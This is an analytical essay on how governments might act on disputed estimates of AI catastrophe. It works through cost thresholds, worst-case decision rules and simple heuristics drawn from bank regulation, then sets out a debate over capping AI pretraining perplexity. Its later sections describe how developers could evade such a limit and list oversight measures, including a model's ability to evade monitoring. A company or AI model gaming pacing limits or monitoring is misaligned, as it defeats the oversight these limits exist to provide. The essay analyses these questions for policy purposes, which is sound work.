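Users of these numbers also need to know what the forecaster assumed people would do. Forecasters can estimate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but there is no such baseline for AI, because developers work on controlling their systems as part of making a product. Some experts on the 2026 panel gave low estimates because they expected early disasters to lead to protective laws. A minister who cited those estimates as a reason not to pass such laws would undermine them, because they assume the laws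 will be passed.

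## Rules for acting when the probability is disputed

A government deciding whether to take a precaution only needs to know if the probability of a catastrophe is high enough to justify the precaution's cost. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on that.

### Where the disagreement matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costing c would halve the expected loss. If the probability of catastrophe without the precaution is p, the precaution pays when:

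0.5 × p × 1,000 > c

A precaution that costs 1 unit is therefore worth taking if p is above 0.2 percent, and one that costs 10 is worth taking if p is above 2 percent. The table applies these thresholds to the median estimates from the 2022 tournament, which were 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts.

| Cost of precaution | Pays if p is above | Net gain if p is 0.38% | Net gain if p is 3% |
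|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | +0.9 | +14 |
| 10 | 2% | −8.1 | +5 |
| 20 | 4% | −18.1 | −5 |

Both estimates support buying the cheapest precaution and rejecting the most expensive. The disagreement matters only for precautions that cost between 1.9 and 15 units. A minister considering the one that costs 10 units could take a weighted average of the two estimates, and she should then buy it only if she gives the experts' estimate more than 62 percent of the weight. She couldn't have calculated this threshold if one group had said "very unlikely" and the other "unlikely".

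The other inputs can matter as much as p. If the precautions cut the expected loss by a tenth instead of half, the first two thresholds rise to 1 and 10 percent. The groups then disagree about the cheapest precaution and both reject the one that costs 10. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 20,000 units and the precautions still halve the expected loss, both groups should buy all three. There is no agreed figure for the loss from extinction, and someone who counts all future generations might set it so high that almost any credence would justify the precautions. The dispute would then be about what people owe the future rather than about the probability.

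The calculation is also unstable if the estimates are. The change of format that moved the public's median estimate from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million would raise the loss needed to justify the cheap precaution from 100 units to 60 million.

These thresholds take into account the size of the possible loss, which a test of accuracy ignores. *Rock is Strong*, a response to an essay by Scott Alexander, describes a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. Suppose he hears one noise a night and a robber comes once in 15 years. His assumption that the noise is the wind is then correct 5,474 times out of 5,475. If checking takes five minutes and his time is worth $15 an hour, 15 years of checks cost about $6,800. That is worth paying to prevent a $20,000 theft but not a $2,000 one, although his assumption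 is equally accurate in both cases.

### Planning for the worst

Some people prefer to decide without the disputed probability. The simplest rule for doing so is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose the precaution that costs 10 works by halving the damage. The worst outcome is a loss of 510 with the precaution and 1,000 without it, so buying it is the maximin choice.

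If the measure instead halves the chance of the catastrophe and leaves the damage unchanged, the expected saving is the same, but the worst outcome is now a loss of 1,010, so maximin rejects it. Maximin would still reject the measure if the chance fell from 3 percent to one in a billion. Testing and monitoring AI systems mostly lower the chance of a disaster, so maximin can rule out paying for them even though it sounds cautious.

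Maxmin expected utility, the rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, avoids this because it compares the worst *expected* results. If a government considers any probability from 0.38 to 3 percent possible, its worst expected loss is 30 units if it does nothing and 25 if it spends 10 on the precaution, so it takes the precaution. It would make the same choice if it simply believed the 3 percent, so the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent has no influence on the decision.

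People who want a different policy then have a reason to argue about which estimates belong in the set. If the government also includes the 25 percent estimate from attendees at the 2026 summit, who were considering a broader kind of catastrophe, it should pay up to 125 units. If it excludes all estimates above 1 percent, it should pay no more than 5.

Worst-case rules work least well when the precaution could also end in catastrophe. A long pause in AI development might let a less careful developer take the lead, or leave the world without a technology that could have stopped a pandemic. If the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 either way, maximin can't rank pausing against continuing unless a small additional loss breaks the tie. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require governments to avoid anything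 that might cause grave harm. Doing nothing might also cause grave harm, so these versions forbid every option.

Maxmin expected utility usually does give an answer here, but the answer depends entirely on the top of each range of risk estimates, where there is usually least evidence. Suppose the total risk is between 0.38 and 3 percent without a pause and between 0.2 and 3.5 percent with one. If we ignore the pause's other disadvantages, the rule favors continuing. If someone revises the 3.5 to 2.5, it favors pausing. A worst-case rule like this is more useful for a precaution that can't itself do much harm, such as an extra month of testing.

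### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where advanced AI will lead and that society should go ahead with it. His essay, also published in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, begins by observing that since the Second World War Americans have been relatively safe under their country's hegemony and have seen no truly radical technological change. Cowen thought this period was ending whatever anyone did about AI, so keeping things as they were was not an option. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many.

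Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizing the inference from "We have literally no idea how it could go" to "Therefore, it'll be fine". He noted that people had used the same argument about AI timelines, and that AI had then moved faster than most of them expected. He added that if astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, the situation would be radically uncertain, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

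Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that the benefits will outweigh the harm. Cowen's account of history also weakens his argument, because if most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, their sense that new technologies turn out well comes from an unusually calm period and may be a poor guide.

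But Cowen's essay contains a better argument than the one Alexander named. Cowen denied that there was a safe alternative. He saw a choice between two uncertain futures, one with American-led AI and one without it, and worst-case rules give little help with such a choice. His argument needs some evidence about what would happen if the United States held back, such as whether China would continue and how carefully. People who discuss that evidence are no longer treating the future as completely unknown.

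People can know some of a technology's near-term dangers without knowing its long-term effects. An engineer in the 1950s could have warned that a particular reactor might melt down, even if he had no idea how nuclear power would affect world politics.

The objection also gives no guidance on how worried to be, because radical uncertainty doesn't put the probability above or below the 0.2 percent in the earlier example. Anyone who recommends going ahead without the precaution is treating the probability as low enough, or the precaution as burdensome or ineffective enough, to justify that choice, and others can ask which.

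### Simple rules for fragile banks

The closest thing to a test of heuristics for dealing with rare disasters comes from banking. *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, contrasts financial regulators with a dog catching a frisbee. The frisbee's flight is complicated, but the dog can catch it by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Regulators had instead made their rules more complex. The first Basel accord, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, had 30 pages in 1988, and the third had 616.

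Much of the extra length was about risk weights. A bank's *leverage ratio* is its capital divided by its total assets. Its *risk-weighted ratio* is its capital divided by a smaller total in which safe-looking assets count for less. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and the following assets.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $30 billion | 0% | $0 |
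| Highly rated mortgage securities | $50 billion | 20% | $10 billion |
| Business loans | $20 billion | 100% | $20 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $30 billion |

The bank's risk-weighted ratio is 13.3 percent, which looks comfortable, but its leverage ratio is only 4 percent. If the mortgage securities lose a tenth of their value, the bank loses $5 billion and has no capital left. Unlike the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio relies on a forecast that such losses won't happen.

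Haldane and his co-author, Vasileios Madouros, looked at data from the end of 2006 on about 100 of the world's largest banks. The leverage ratio helped predict which banks would fail in the financial crisis, but the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relation to failure.

David Aikman, Gigerenzer and their colleagues followed this up in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper on 116 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets. They counted a bank as failed if it survived only because a government rescued it. Simple indicators again often did better than complex ones. They also built a *fast-and-frugal tree*, which asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop at any of them. A bank with a leverage ratio below about 4 percent got a red flag at once, however good its other figures were. Any other bank went on to questions about its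 market value and how it funded itself. The Swiss bank UBS got a red flag at the first question and later needed a rescue.

The tree did about as well as regressions that used more information. It flagged about four in five of the banks that failed, and also about half of those that survived. Since roughly a third of the banks failed, about half of the flags were false alarms. A supervisor might accept that, because a false alarm may lead only to a closer inspection. But if only one bank in a hundred were going to fail, a tree with the same error rates would raise around 60 false alarms for every failure it caught.

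These are good results for Gigerenzer's programme on a problem where mistakes are very costly. However, they come from a single crisis in which banks failed together, so the 116 banks provide far fewer than 116 independent tests. Aikman and colleagues also chose the questions and cut-offs by looking at banks that had already failed. There is no such record of AI catastrophes from which to set an equivalent of the 4 percent cut-off.

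The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure so well because many countries didn't regulate it before the crisis, so banks there had no reason to manage it. Once a limit on leverage binds, a bank can swap its government bonds for risky loans and raise its expected profit without needing more capital. Haldane argued that complex rules are open to manipulation too, especially when big banks estimate the risk weights with their own models. After the crisis, regulators kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent in case the weights were wrong.

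### Precautions that pay anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider extinction estimates too unreliable for policy, recommend measures that suit a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Under the earlier formula, a precaution that also brings an ordinary benefit b is worth taking when p is above (c − b)/500. A measure that costs 10 and saves 9 in everyday harm is worth taking if the probability is above 0.2 percent, so superforecasters and experts can both support it. If it saves 10 or more, it covers its cost even if the probability is zero.

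Repairing software flaws faster and detecting disease outbreaks better would help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, and also against people who misuse AI. A government could do both without first settling the dispute over the probability of extinction.

The method selects measures whose value depends little on the disputed risk, so it may leave most of that risk in place. Suppose ten such measures together cut a 3 percent chance of catastrophe to 2.8 percent. Someone who believes the 3 percent estimate should welcome them but still want something much more expensive, such as a limit on the most capable systems, and sceptics will still disagree about that. A robust policy also has to help, or at least do no harm, under every view that people take seriously. This condition is hard to meet for policies that affect who leads in AI.

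### Describing the disaster first

People who can't agree on one number for all AI catastrophes might do better by considering particular catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a form that the US government sends to insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. The form describes a hypothetical attack in which a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, with the wind speed and direction specified. Insurers have to estimate their losses on property, lost business and injured workers, even though no such attack has ever happened.

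Carpenter and colleagues want to do this regularly for advanced AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters working independently would give each scenario a probability and a range of losses, and decision-makers would combine the results. Carpenter and colleagues think AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty in the narrow sense, because people can't list the harmful events, let alone give them probabilities. Their view is close to Gigerenzer's later one, but they respond by trying to list more of these events.

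Their model sorts events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In its simplest form it treats total losses as a sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose AI causes two small accidents a year that cost 1 unit each. An analyst who looks only at history would put the expected loss at 2 units a year. Then a team describes a plausible attack on a power grid, and the underwriters estimate that it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost 400 units. That adds 4 units a year, so the expected loss triples to 6 even though no such attack has occurred.

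The method still needs probabilities. If the underwriters are wrong about the attack by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could range from 2.4 to 42 units. Underwriters are good at pricing risks partly because they see claims, and here there would be none. Still, the steps of an attack on a power grid are more familiar than "AI catastrophe", and engineers can check some of them.

Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because writing out the details will make any implausible step visible. That may be optimistic, because each added detail makes a story less probable, yet the betting experiments that Arkes and colleagues found suggest that people often treat two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Separating the writers from the underwriters should help, because the underwriters have no stake in the story.

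Scenarios also go out of date. The paper cites a 2024 RAND study in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was useful evidence about the models of the time, but someone would have to repeat the exercise to learn anything about the models of 2026.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such scenarios a formal place in regulation. Developers would model the paths from a hazard to actual harm, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that society had agreed in advance to tolerate. The paper finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers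 can often give such guarantees because they designed the system from known parts, but AI developers mostly can't, because training produces systems whose workings they don't fully understand.

### A limit on perplexity

A different kind of rule would stop developers from taking models past a certain level of ability until their safeguards catch up. Karnofsky has proposed commitments of this form, in which a company agrees to shut down a model if it shows a specified dangerous ability. Developers can follow such a rule without knowing the probability of catastrophe, as long as someone measures the ability.

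In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as a measure and published the company's own figures for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity* shows how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

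Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits in general terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their plan as a series of steps, each requiring safeguards beforehand.

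Perplexity has some of the attractions of the leverage ratio. It is a single number, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about extinction, and it keeps falling after other tests have become too easy. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

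The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four of OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
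| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the chart is right, a company that had promised in 2023 not to improve much on GPT-4's perplexity could have kept its promise and still built GPT-5.2.

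### When developers can respond to the rule

AI developers would know about a limit and have billions of dollars at stake, so they could change their behavior in response to it. By contrast, a frisbee doesn't change course because a dog has learned to catch it, and flu doesn't spread differently because someone uses last week's figure to predict it.

Developers could evade the limit by deliberately raising a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, and a company might raise perplexity by accident when it changes its training method for good reasons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*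 (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan thinks developers would lose almost nothing by deliberately raising perplexity to evade the limit.

Companies could also obey a cap on pretraining and put their effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects a cap to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give AI unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could therefore slow AI development but make AI less safe, much as a limit on leverage alone can push banks into riskier loans.

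Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that ratio held under a limit, developers would take about two years to make the progress they now make in one.

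There is good reason to think the 52 percent figure would not hold under a limit, because it comes from a period when nobody had one to work around. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned governments not to rely on such figures, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Ivanov himself says the result may not transfer to a world where other methods are the only way forward.

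A rule that relies on one cue can fail even if nobody tries to evade it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Within about a year, better methods had made the amount of training computation a much less informative cue.

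Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still support a perplexity limit. They think people would catch the worst abuses and could then improve the standard, and that leaving out reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. They worry more about what they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the limit, and if a company later broke the limit or the methods leaked, AI might quickly catch up to where it would have been without it. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. Their case depends on a limit being better than none, and Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is a reason to doubt that this is true of a limit on perplexity alone.

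Kaplan's alternative uses more cues: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists similar ideas among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes for legislation. These include giving evaluators the same access as employees and limiting how fast AI improves itself. Amodei would also have companies wait a set number of days before using their strongest new models for AI research.

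Adding perplexity makes four measures, and a developer would find it much harder to distort all of them at once. As in the fast-and-frugal tree for banks, good figures elsewhere can't cancel a red flag. But more measures also produce more false alarms. If each of the four has an independent 10 percent chance of crossing its threshold by mistake, the chance that at least one will is 34 percent. Every unnecessary stop would also give people who want to abandon the limit a stronger case.

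Someone still has to decide where to set the limits. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so there is no equivalent of the banks' 4 percent to copy. Suppose again that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that delay causes a loss of 10 units under a strict limit and 1 unit under a loose one. If the probability of catastrophe is 3 percent, the strict limit's extra 9 units are justified if it cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by at least 30 percentage points more than the loose one does. If the probability is 0.38 percent, no amount of extra protection would justify them.
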